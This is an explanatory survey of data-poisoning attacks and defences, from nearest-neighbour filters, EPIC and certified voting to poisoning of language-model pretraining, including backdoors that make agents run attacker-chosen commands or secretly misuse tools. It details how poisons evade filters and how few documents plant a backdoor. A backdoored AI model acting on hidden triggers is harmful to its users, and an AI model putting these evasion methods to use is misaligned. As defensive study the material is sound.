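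Honest labels can also defeat the retraining check. If the marketplace retrains without a group of spatulas with stickers, the new model will probably still classify them as kitchen tools. That matches their label, so the marketplace would put them back. The check is more likely to catch a peeler made by feature collision, because its features resemble a knife's and the new model may classify it as a weapon.

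### Comparing labels with the neighbours

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) designed a filter for that kind of poison in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. For each training picture, it finds the $k$ nearest pictures in feature space and counts their labels. If another label is more common among them than the picture's own, the filter removes the picture. The seller's picture of a peeler is labelled "kitchen tool" but lies among weapons in feature space, so the filter removes it.

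Peri and colleagues report that the filter detects over 99% of poisons on CIFAR-10. Against feature collision, with $k=5{,}000$, it removed 799 of 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean pictures. Against the convex polytope attack, with $k=50$, it removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean pictures. No attack succeeded after filtering, although all had succeeded without it.

Poisons can protect one another by crowding together. If $p$ poisons form a tight group among pictures of another class, each has $p-1$ neighbours with its own label. The other $k-(p-1)$ neighbours have the other class's label, as long as $k$ is at least $p-1$. The filter removes the poison only if the second number is larger:

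$$k-(p-1)>p-1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad k>2(p-1).$$

With 50 poisons and $k=50$, 49 of each poison's nearest neighbours share its label and one does not, so the filter keeps it. With $k=100$, 49 share its label and 51 do not, so the filter removes it.

The defender doesn't know $p$, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting $k$ to between one and two times the number of pictures in a class. With 50 pictures per class and $k=50$, the attacker would need at least 26 poisons, and for the test with $k=5{,}000$, they would need 2,501. Beating this filter by crowding therefore takes many poisons if the defender chooses $k$ well.

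Rare classes are a bigger problem. If the marketplace has only 30 pictures of weapons, a large $k$ brings kitchen tools into the vote once there are no more weapons to count against the peeler. In the experiments, protection weakened when the class under attack was less than about 70% of the size of the others. Duplicating its pictures until the classes were the same size restored nearly perfect protection.

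The filter also depends on good features and on the poisons lying near the target. Peri and colleagues used networks they had first trained on clean data, which a developer training from scratch on scraped pictures doesn't have. Some attacks, such as gradient matching, don't place their poisons near the target. In a test reported in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, the filter lowered gradient matching's success rate only from 25% to 21%.

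### Changing the training instead

Another approach is to make training less sensitive to any poisons that remain. Augmentation may disrupt the small pixel patterns that make a poison work. Borgnia and colleagues argued in 2021 that strong augmentation can remove poisoning and backdoors without reducing accuracy. But ordinary crops and flips lost most of their protective effect once Geiping and colleagues' attacker simulated them. Strong augmentation needs testing against an attacker who simulates it before developers rely on it.

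Training can also limit how much each example changes the model. If $g_i$ is the gradient from example $i$ and $C$ is the limit, the developer replaces it with

$$\tilde g_i=g_i\cdot\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right)$$

and adds random noise to the total. This method, differentially private training, comes from research on privacy. It makes attacks much less likely to succeed, but honest examples with large gradients also lose influence, including unusual pictures that the model needs to learn from.

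Adversarial training also lowers accuracy. The developer trains the model on pictures with small changes chosen to make it fail, which makes its features less sensitive to such changes. In Peri and colleagues' tests, this stopped 98.6% of convex polytope attacks but reduced accuracy from about 94% to 85%. Wu and colleagues warn that adversarial training may not work against backdoors.

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* introduces EPIC, a defence that removes examples during training. It relies on the finding that a few poisons are often responsible for most of an attack's effect. When the victim trained from scratch, one attack with a set of 500 gradient-matching poisons succeeded using only 8% of them. Each effective poison starts from a different picture, and its gradient moves towards the target's along its own path, so partway through training that gradient resembles few others in its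 class.

After a warm-up period, EPIC repeatedly looks for these isolated examples. For each class $V$, it picks a set $S$ of at most $m$ representative examples, called medoids, that makes this sum small:

$$\sum_{i\in V}\ \min_{j\in S}\ \|g_i-g_j\|.$$

EPIC then assigns every example to its nearest medoid and removes from the training set any medoid that has no other examples assigned to it. To save time, it compares only last-layer gradients.

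The table compares defences against gradient matching, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and networks trained from scratch. All figures are percentages. "Short" means 40 passes through the data and "long" means 200. The EPIC figures use 10% of the examples as medoids.

| Defence | Attack success, short | Accuracy, short | Attack success, long | Accuracy, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 92.48 | 45 | 94.95 |
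| Deep k-NN | 21 | 91.86 | not tested | not tested |
| Spectral signatures | 17 | 90.13 | 10 | 92.99 |
| Activation clustering | 9 | 84.20 | 11 | 90.88 |
| Differentially private training | 2 | 70.34 | 2 | 80.71 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 1 | 90.67 | not tested | not tested |
| EPIC | 2.7 | 90.92 | 2.3 | 92.50 |

Adversarial poisoning, a method by Geiping and colleagues, adds newly made poisons during training so that the network learns to resist them. It worked about as well as EPIC, but a short run took around two hours, compared with 22 minutes for EPIC and 15 without a defence. EPIC's long run took 110 minutes, compared with 78 without a defence. The EPIC paper calls this "nearly no extra time", which understates an increase of about 41%.

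EPIC lowers accuracy more against some attacks than others. Against Sleeper Agent, a hidden-trigger backdoor made by gradient matching, it cut the attack's success rate from 78.54% to 11.55%, but accuracy fell from 94.42% to 88.28%. When the victim retrained only the last layer, EPIC cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 86% to 1% with no loss of accuracy.

The paper assumes an attacker who knows about EPIC, but its experiments use poisons made without EPIC in mind. To evade EPIC, an attacker would need effective poisons whose gradients are similar enough to form a group. The paper argues that making them would take too much computation and might weaken the attack, but it leaves one possible method, choosing better starting pictures, to future work. In Koh and colleagues' linear models, stacked poisons evaded a filter that removes isolated examples, so the low attack success rates reported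 against EPIC are provisional until someone tests a similar attack on it. The paper also proves a bound on how much removing examples affects the training loss, but this doesn't guarantee that an attack will fail.

### Backdoors built to blend in

Chen and colleagues thought that activation clustering would be hard to evade because the attacker would have to make poisons produce the right activations in a network whose architecture and settings they don't control. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to evade the defence without calculating any activations.

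The attacker adds the trigger to pictures from every class but gives only some of them the false label, leaving the rest correctly labelled. Because the trigger alone no longer determines the label, the network has to combine it with other features of the picture, which brings the poisons closer to the clean examples.

The correctly labelled pictures also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker uses faint, varied versions of the trigger in the training data and the full version when attacking the finished model. In one of the two attacks, Adaptive-Blend, the trigger is a faint image laid over the whole picture. The attacker cuts it into 16 pieces and adds a random half of them to each poisoned picture at 15% opacity, then uses all 16 at 20% against the finished model. The other attack, Adaptive-Patch, uses small patches in a similar way.

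Qi and colleagues tested these attacks on CIFAR-10 against four filters, including the newer SCAn and SPECTRE. All four assume that poisons form a separate group in feature space. The table gives the backdoor's success rate in per cent after filtering and retraining. For comparison, it includes the clean-label backdoor by Turner and colleagues, which doesn't try to evade the filters.

| Filter | Turner's clean-label backdoor | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
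|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6 | 76.5 | 97.5 |
| Spectral signatures | 40.8 | 62.0 | 93.1 |
| Activation clustering | 62.2 | 76.0 | 97.5 |
| SCAn | 32.9 | 78.2 | 97.5 |
| SPECTRE | 1.6 | 69.0 | 94.8 |

SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisons in each of six older attacks, but only 6.9% of the falsely labelled poisons in Adaptive-Blend and none of those in Adaptive-Patch. The attacks used only 150 falsely labelled poisons and became much easier to detect with 1,000. They also depended on the correctly labelled pictures. Without these, SPECTRE found 67.3% of the poisons in Adaptive-Blend, and the attack's success rate after filtering fell to 9.1%.

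Someone who already knew which examples Qi and colleagues had poisoned could still draw a boundary that partly separated them from the clean ones. The four filters tested did not find such a boundary without that knowledge, but a better filter might.

The knife seller could not carry out this attack either, because some of the poisons need false labels. The attack shows that poisons need not form a separate group in feature space, but not whether an attacker with only honest labels could hide them as well.

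### Is a backdoor different from any other feature?

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection to filtering. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and kept the label "cat". The trained model then tended to answer "cat" when they put a hat on something else. Every label in the training set was correct, and cats in hats could easily occur in honest data.

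Models can learn triggers from ordinary data, without an attacker. A model trained on ImageNet tends to label a picture of something else "tennis ball" when someone adds a tennis ball to it, and deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that activation clustering could not tell sets of pictures with such natural triggers from clean sets, and gave many of the clean sets higher scores.

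Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can detect backdoors in general without assumptions about the clean data or the attack. The filters by Tran and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues assume that poisoned examples separate from clean ones in feature space. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, which isn't true of a hat, or that poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean pictures, which may be false when their labels are correct. Defences with provable guarantees also need assumptions about the clean data to keep the model accurate.

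The conclusion rests on examples and applies to detection from the data without such assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives a stricter result, in which the backdoored model looks exactly like an honestly trained one, but the attacker must control the training or its randomness.

Arguably, a developer would want to know about the hats whoever put them there. Khaddaj and colleagues base their own defence on a similar idea. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They argue that if some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason to remove the planted one first.

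To measure strength, let $g(k)$ be the model's average performance on examples with a feature when $k$ training examples contain it. The feature's strength is the gain from one more:

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k).$$

The defender doesn't know which feature to measure, so the method estimates how much each training picture affects the model's answer on every other one. It then searches for groups of pictures that strongly reinforce one another, and usually removes the 10% of pictures that appear most often in such groups.

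In eight experiments on CIFAR-10, four with false labels and four with correct ones, filtering raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger from between 11% and 76% to between 83% and 85%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The method needs a very large amount of computing, because each experiment required training 100,000 models on random parts of the data.

The assumption failed at first in one experiment with 5% poison. Half of the dataset already contained so many poisons that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on smaller parts of the data fixed this, but the researchers noticed the problem by comparing the results with the true list of poisons, which a real defender wouldn't have.

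The eight experiments use standard attacks. None uses the attacks by Qi and colleagues, which deliberately weaken the link between the trigger and the answer and so might also make the trigger a weaker feature.

Results for the older filters also vary between papers. In Qi and colleagues' test, SPECTRE removed every poison from Turner and colleagues' clean-label backdoor, while the backdoor still had a 40.8% success rate after filtering with spectral signatures. In Khaddaj and colleagues' test, spectral signatures did much better than SPECTRE. With 5% poison, they raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger from 41.89% to 85.60%, while SPECTRE raised it to 51.18%. The two tests used different networks and numbers of poisons, so neither ranking can be assumed to hold for the marketplace.

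### Which defences need honest labels?

An attacker who could write labels would submit many copies of the knife photograph itself, labelled "kitchen tool". EPIC would probably keep the copies, because their gradients would be nearly identical and they would form a group. EPIC therefore relies on honest labelling, which forces the attacker to start from different pictures and leaves the effective poisons isolated. Deep k-NN could still remove the copies if $k$ were more than about twice their number and the marketplace had enough pictures of similar knives.

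SPECTRE and the other filters that assume separation rely on honest labels in another way, because Qi and colleagues' attacks on them need some false labels. But honest labels also weaken the signal that these filters look for, so they don't make the filters reliable. Limiting gradients doesn't depend on who writes the labels, but it lowered accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points in the tests above. If the marketplace replaced its labelling staff with sellers' captions, it would have to test its other defences again.

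## What protection can be proved?

Researchers tested all of the defences above by attacking them, so a better attack can show that a defence is weaker than it seemed. A certified defence has a proof that covers every attack within a stated budget, including attacks not yet invented. The guarantee is useful only if real attacks stay within that budget and the proof's assumptions hold in practice.

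Some certificates limit the model's average loss, while others guarantee that its answer on one particular input would stay the same. A limit on average loss doesn't help the marketplace much against the knife seller, because a model that misclassifies at most 7% of pictures can still misclassify the picture of the knife.

### Limiting the average loss

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang proved a limit on average loss in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. It applies to linear classifiers that train on whatever passes a fixed filter. The attacker adds poisons equal to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the $n$ clean examples and can place them anywhere in the permitted set $\mathcal{F}$. For any parameters $\theta$, define

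$$U(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ell(\theta;x,y)\;+\;\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

The sum gives the average loss of $\theta$ on the clean data. The other term is the most that the poisons could add, which they do if they are all at the permitted position that $\theta$ fits worst. Training finds the parameters with the lowest total loss on clean data and poisons together, so that total cannot exceed $U(\theta)$. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean data alone cannot exceed $U(\theta)$ either. This holds for every $\theta$, so the researchers search for the $\theta$ that gives the lowest limit.

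Suppose some $\theta$ has an average clean loss of 0.03 and a loss of at most 2 on any permitted example. With 3% poison, the limit is $0.03+0.03\times 2=0.09$. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1 in these models, so the trained model misclassifies at most 9% of the clean training examples.

Extending the limit to new inputs requires assuming that the loss on the training data is close to the loss on new data, and that the filter does not remove clean examples that matter much to the model. The loss function also has to be convex, which rules out deep networks. With a non-convex loss, an attacker might steer training into a poor solution that it cannot get out of.

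With 30% poison, the certified error was at most 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and 10% for telling dogs from fish. None of the attacks tested on either task raised the error above 4%. On film reviews, an attack with 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, so no valid proof could have set a limit below 23% there. Koh and colleagues later broke all five filters on film reviews.

Those filters used the true centroid of each class, which a real defender doesn't know. When the filters calculated the centroids from the poisoned data, 30% poison raised the error to 40% on the digits and 22% on dogs and fish. The researchers could still certify both datasets against up to 5% poison. Calculating the limit also requires clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

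### One poison, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, certify individual predictions, and their method works with deep networks:

1. Compute a hash of each training example, which is a number that depends only on that example. For pictures, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
2. Divide the hash by $k$ and use the remainder to assign the example to one of $k$ parts.
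3. Train a separate model on each part.
4. Give each new input to all $k$ models and return the answer with the most votes.

An inserted picture goes into only one part, so it can change only one model. The other $k-1$ models are the same ones the developer would have trained without it. This requires that training on the same part always produces the same model, so the developer sorts the examples in each part and fixes the random seed.

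Suppose the marketplace trains 250 models. When they classify the knife photograph, 150 vote "weapon", 60 vote "kitchen tool" and 40 vote for other categories. In the worst case, each poison changes a different model's vote from "weapon" to "kitchen tool", which narrows the lead by two. After $r$ insertions, "weapon" still wins if

$$150-r>60+r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r<45.$$

With 44 insertions, "weapon" wins by 106 votes to 104. A 45th produces a tie at 105. The method breaks ties by a fixed order of categories, so the answer survives the 45th insertion only if "weapon" comes before "kitchen tool" in that order. In general, if the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the certified number of insertions is

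$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

The proof doesn't depend on what the poisons look like or who labelled them. A seller who knows the hash could spread the poisons so that each reaches a different model, but the proof already covers this case. Deleting an example counts as one change, while altering one counts as two because its hash may change and move it to another part.

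The marketplace can compute this certificate without clean data, by counting the votes of models trained on the data it has. The certificate means that removing up to 44 poisoned examples would not have changed the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly and can certify against a given poisoning budget.

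*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the same certificate covers backdoors if the trigger would not fool models trained without poisoned data. For a backdoor, the models vote on the picture with the trigger in it.

### Why more votes can mean less protection

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. "Insertions survived" is the budget at which certified accuracy is 50%, and the two accuracy columns are in per cent.

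| Dataset | Models | Pictures per model | Insertions survived | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 50 | 448 | 95.85 | 76.97 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 509 | 93.36 | 49.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 70.16 | 56.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 5 | 55.65 | 35.17 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | none | 44.52 | 23.20 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 20 | 89.20 | 73.94 |
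| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 4 | 55.90 | 35.64 |

The certificate can never exceed $k/2$, so a large certificate requires many models, each trained on less data. On MNIST, a model trained on only 20 digits is right about half the time, and voting cancels out most of the mistakes. CIFAR-10 is harder, and going from 50 models to 250 lowers both the accuracy and the certificate. Ordinary networks reached 92% to 95% on CIFAR-10 in the tests of EPIC, so the best setting here loses more than 20 percentage points of accuracy in exchange for withstanding nine insertions.

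Training is fairly quick because each model uses so little data. The 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor, and the 3,000 MNIST models about 13.5 hours. Prediction adds a larger, continuing computing load because every new input has to go through all of the models.

If a model needs $m$ examples to be reliable, a dataset of $N$ examples can support about $N/m$ models, and the certificate can cover at most $N/2m$ poisons. Doubling the data therefore roughly doubles the number of poisons that can be covered, but their share of the dataset stays about the same. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on the robustness of any defence. If the conjecture is right, partitioning and voting comes within a constant factor of that limit, as long as the models learn from as few examples as possible. *Improved Certified Defenses against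 Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger certificates by using each example in several models.

Rare categories are a serious problem for the marketplace. If it has only 30 pictures of weapons and splits its data among 250 models, at least 220 of the models are trained without any. "Weapon" would then lose almost every vote, even without an attack.

Levine and Feizi's certificates are much larger against an attacker who can change only labels. Each model can then learn features from all the pictures, because only the labels have to stay in separate parts. On CIFAR-10, this version's certificate covered 392 changed labels, with an accuracy of 89.02%. The marketplace can't use this version because the seller controls the pictures, not the labels.

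### Removing small changes to the pictures

*Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) proves protection only against the small pixel changes that many clean-label attacks rely on. The defence adds random noise to every training picture, then removes it with a diffusion model, a network that turns noisy pictures into clean ones. This also removes much of the attacker's pattern. The developer then trains on the cleaned pictures.

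For a certificate, the developer repeats the whole process many times with fresh noise and lets the resulting models vote. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ a cautious estimate of the share of models that give the winning answer. If $p$ is above one half, the answer is safe with high probability against any change to the training pictures of size up to

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

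where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The noise changes the training set much more than the attacker does. If almost all noisy versions lead to the same answer, a small deliberate change cannot overturn the majority.

The size $R$ is a total for the whole training set, and it is about 0.58 when $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.99$. Shifting every pixel of a single CIFAR-10 picture by 16 steps out of 255 produces a change of 3.48, six times as large, and the attacks in the paper altered 500 pictures. Levine and Feizi describe similarly small certificates from an earlier noise-based method by Weber and colleagues, which covered a total change of at most 2 pixels across 13,007 pictures.

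This threat model also treats the attacker's original pictures as part of the clean data. If the seller posts an unaltered photograph of a real peeler that happens to resemble the knife, the change is zero, and the certificate doesn't protect against the photograph's effect. Partitioning and voting would count it as one insertion. Denoising doesn't certify against backdoors either, because in a backdoor attack the attacker also alters the test picture. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) deals with that case.

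Certification takes a lot of computing time. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models, which took only 1.7 days on a graphics processor because each model trained in 15 seconds. Training 10,000 models that each take a day would take 10,000 days. The models' accuracy ranged from 92% with little noise to 58% with a lot.

A defender who doesn't need a certificate can denoise and train just once, and this stopped many attacks. In fine-tuning with $\sigma=0.1$, Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to zero, while accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%. When the victim trained from scratch, gradient matching's success rate fell from 65% to 9%, but accuracy fell from 92.3% to 86.5%. The paper calls the loss of accuracy "negligible", which is true only for fine-tuning.

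Some results were worse. When the attacker limited the total change to each picture instead of the change to each pixel, gradient matching still succeeded in 54% of trials with $\sigma=0.1$. The success rate of Sleeper Agent, the hidden-trigger backdoor, rose from 40.5% to 66.5%. Increasing $\sigma$ to 0.25 reduced these rates to 10% and 19.5%, but also cut accuracy to about 72%.

Hong and colleagues found that attacks often failed even with changes far too large to certify. They conclude that current attacks are weak, or that a better proof could certify more. The attacks in these tests were also not adaptive.

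### Following the parameters through training

Certifying a single model is also possible. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) calculate how far poisons could move each parameter. Their method tracks each parameter's lowest and highest possible values, which are equal at the start. After each training step, which uses one batch of examples, the method widens this range to include any value that the worst poisons in the batch could have caused, starting from any parameters that earlier poisons could have produced. If, after training, one category's lowest possible score is higher than every other category's highest, the method certifies the answer.

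Suppose a developer trains a one-parameter model with a step size of 0.1 and batches of 100 examples, and limits each example's gradient to between $-1$ and $1$. An attacker who replaces 5 examples in a batch can change the average gradient by at most $5\times 2/100=0.1$, and so the parameter by at most 0.01. After 50 such steps, the parameter could be up to 0.5 above or below its clean value. In a real network the range widens faster, because the gradients of honest examples depend on parameters that are uncertain.

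The calculation also assumes that the poisons have the worst possible effect on every parameter at once, which no real set of poisons could do. Useful guarantees therefore often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual, and they are weaker when there are many categories. The budget applies to each batch, so it can't be compared directly with a budget for the whole dataset.

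The method usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. In a test with false labels on MNIST, it never did better than Levine and Feizi's method, which used 3,000 models. Its strongest results come from easier settings. In one, Sosnin and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network that sorts retina scans into normal and abnormal, having already trained the earlier layers to resist slight alterations to the scans. They could certify that the retrained model would be no less accurate than the original with up to about 500 slightly altered scans in each batch of 6,000.

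These ranges are sound, meaning the method never certifies an answer that poisons could change, but they are not complete, so it may fail to certify a safe answer. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) achieves both by writing the choice of poisons, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Its exact solution gives the worst possible attack and the maximum damage. So far this works only for small linear models, and the guarantee applies to one training run with a fixed starting point and order of examples. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the approximate method to differential privacy and to unlearning, which removes the influence of particular examples from a trained model.

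### Certifying generated text

When a language model writes text, a poison that changes one token (a word or part of one) can affect everything after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends partitioning and voting to this case. The method fine-tunes one model on each part of the data, and the models vote on every token. All of the models then continue from the winning token. The certificate for a passage is the smallest certificate of any token in it.

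They distinguish between stability, which means that no token changes, and validity, which means that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful token or phrase. Validity is easier to guarantee. Suppose 250 models vote on a word, with 150 votes for the winner, 60 for the runner-up and none for a harmful word. An attacker could change the winner to another word with as few as 45 poisons, but would need at least 75 to make the harmful word win, because moving 75 votes to it from the winner only produces a tie.

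Ghitu and Wicker tested validity on a system that chooses which software tool to use for a request. They divided 50,000 training examples among 500 models. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system choose a different tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. That comparison doesn't show how much dividing the data reduced accuracy.

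All 500 models trained in under two hours on one graphics processor, but running them one after another took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Retraining only the last three layers of each model made answers about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163 examples.

The guarantees were much weaker for preference tuning, in which a model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. With 20 models and simple voting, the certified stable part of an answer averaged about six tokens against one poison and half a token or less against nine. Validity, which means that the attacker cannot force the next token of a known harmful answer, lasted an average of eight or nine tokens against nine poisons.

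Ghitu and Wicker also certify several prompts together, assuming the attacker has to succeed on all of them. This extends validity to at least 21 tokens against nine poisons. This joint certificate would not protect against an attacker who, like the seller, needs only one bad answer.

### Certified budgets and attack budgets

On difficult tasks, certified budgets are usually far below the budgets researchers give their attackers. The table compares the two; the figure for denoising comes from the example with $\sigma=0.25$.

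| Setting | Certified budget | Budget in attack experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Voting on CIFAR-10, 50 models | 9 insertions | 25 to 500 poisons |
| Denoising on CIFAR-10 | A sixth of the change to one fully altered picture | 500 altered pictures |
| Voting in preference tuning, 20 models | At most 9 examples | 10% of the dataset |

Voting can still help against attacks that exceed the certified budget, but the following results are experimental and do not prove any protection. Hong and colleagues tested run-off election, a later voting defence by Rezaei and colleagues that trains 250 models. With 500 poisons, gradient matching succeeded 10% of the time against this defence, though accuracy was only 70.2%. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference-tuning data to make models insert mentions of Tesla into their answers. The attack's highest success rate fell from 48.9% with one model to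 5.7% with 20.

The marketplace also cannot know whether the seller posted 44 pictures or 400. It could assign pictures to parts by website or account instead of by pixel values. Each source would then affect only one vote, however many pictures it supplied, and the certificate would cover a number of sources instead of a number of pictures. A seller who posted from enough accounts could still exceed that number.

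For language models, Ghitu and Wicker's certificates cover only the data used after pretraining. Their models all start from the same pretrained network, so poisoned pretraining text could affect every vote. Partitioning the pretraining text as well would be extremely expensive. To guarantee protection against 250 poisoned documents, the number that worked in Souly and colleagues' experiments, a developer would need about 500 separately pretrained models, even if they all voted the same way. Each model would learn from only about 0.2% of the text.

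## What changes with large language models?

Developers train language models on far more text than anyone could read, much of it from the public web. The models learn to predict this text, so whoever writes a page controls both the input and the correct output. The certificates for these models cover only the data used after pretraining, so what we know about poisoned pretraining text comes from experiments. These mostly test how much text an attacker needs and whether the effect lasts through later training.

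### How many documents does an attacker need?

Souly and colleagues based their figure of 250 documents on 72 models of four sizes, which they trained from scratch. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest models. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and repeated every combination three times.

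Each poisoned document began normally and turned into random tokens after a trigger phrase. To measure the effect, the researchers had the models continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results. For a text with tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$, perplexity is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisons, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size.

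They found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of their share. Packing many of them into one training step made them less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. An attacker whose pages are scattered around the web would rarely have many of them fall in the same step.

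The number of poisons also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They fitted this equation to the results, where $S$ is the attack success rate, $n$ the number of training examples and $k$ the number of poisons:

$$S=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}}.$$

For a success rate of 80%, the equation gives about 30 poisons when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000, so a dataset 100 times larger takes only about four more. The researchers warn that other equations could fit the data nearly as well, so this one is no guide to much larger datasets.

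Someone who contributes text to the web could write the poisoned documents used in the pretraining experiments, and the attack could work if a developer collected them. But the fine-tuning attack requires the attacker to supply harmful answers as well as requests, which a dishonest contractor might be able to do.

Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to plant, and behaviours more useful to an attacker may take more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to plant a backdoor that would make a 4-billion-parameter model secretly misuse a software tool. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when those examples made up 49% of the fine-tuning data. Success became common at about 1,000. This supports Souly and colleagues' claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but it shows that 250 are not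 always enough. The attacker again had to supply complete examples, including the model's tool calls.

### Does the effect last through later training?

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers apply instruction tuning and usually preference tuning. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. An attacker who can only post web pages needs the backdoor to survive all of this training.

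Souly and colleagues tested whether a simple form of later training would remove their German backdoor. When they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on German questions with English answers, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model that they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%. But these examples directly contradict the planted behaviour, and a developer unaware of the attack would have no particular reason to include them.

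Souly and colleagues describe experiments in which Zhang and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data. A backdoor that made the model produce gibberish survived instruction and preference tuning, while one that made it comply with harmful requests mostly did not. The difference may arise because developers routinely train models to refuse harmful requests. Similarly, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference tuning deactivated a backdoor planted during instruction tuning to stop the model from refusing requests.

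This can't be the whole explanation, because Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors could persist through safety training, especially in larger models. However, they planted their backdoors after pretraining.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that poisoned web text can affect a finished product. Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command the attacker had chosen.

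When the trigger could occur naturally in a user's request, the attack on the largest model had a success rate of 92.0% after instruction tuning, 91.3% after preference tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. When the trigger was rare and the attacker would have to insert it into something the agent reads, the success rate after reinforcement learning was only 10.5%.

These rates look higher than they would in most other studies because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a single failure to behave as a success for the attacker. If the chance on each attempt is $q$, the chance of at least one success is

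$$1-(1-q)^{32}.$$

An average chance of about 8% per attempt would produce 92.7%, and about 0.35% would produce 10.5%. Counting this way is reasonable for an agent with many users, since the attacker may need only one success, but 92.7% doesn't mean the agent misbehaves nine times out of ten.

The final success rate with the natural trigger was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. All three were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger models either learned more from the same poisons or retained more of what they learned. Results from three small models are not enough to predict what would happen in a model a hundred times larger.

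Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who contributes text to the web and knows nothing about the model or its later training. The attacker's main difficulty is the volume of text required. A poisoning rate of 0.1% requires 100 million tokens, or about 60,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Some attacks still worked at 0.0005%, which is 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also assume that the documents reach the training set, so they do not test whether a developer's filters would stop them.

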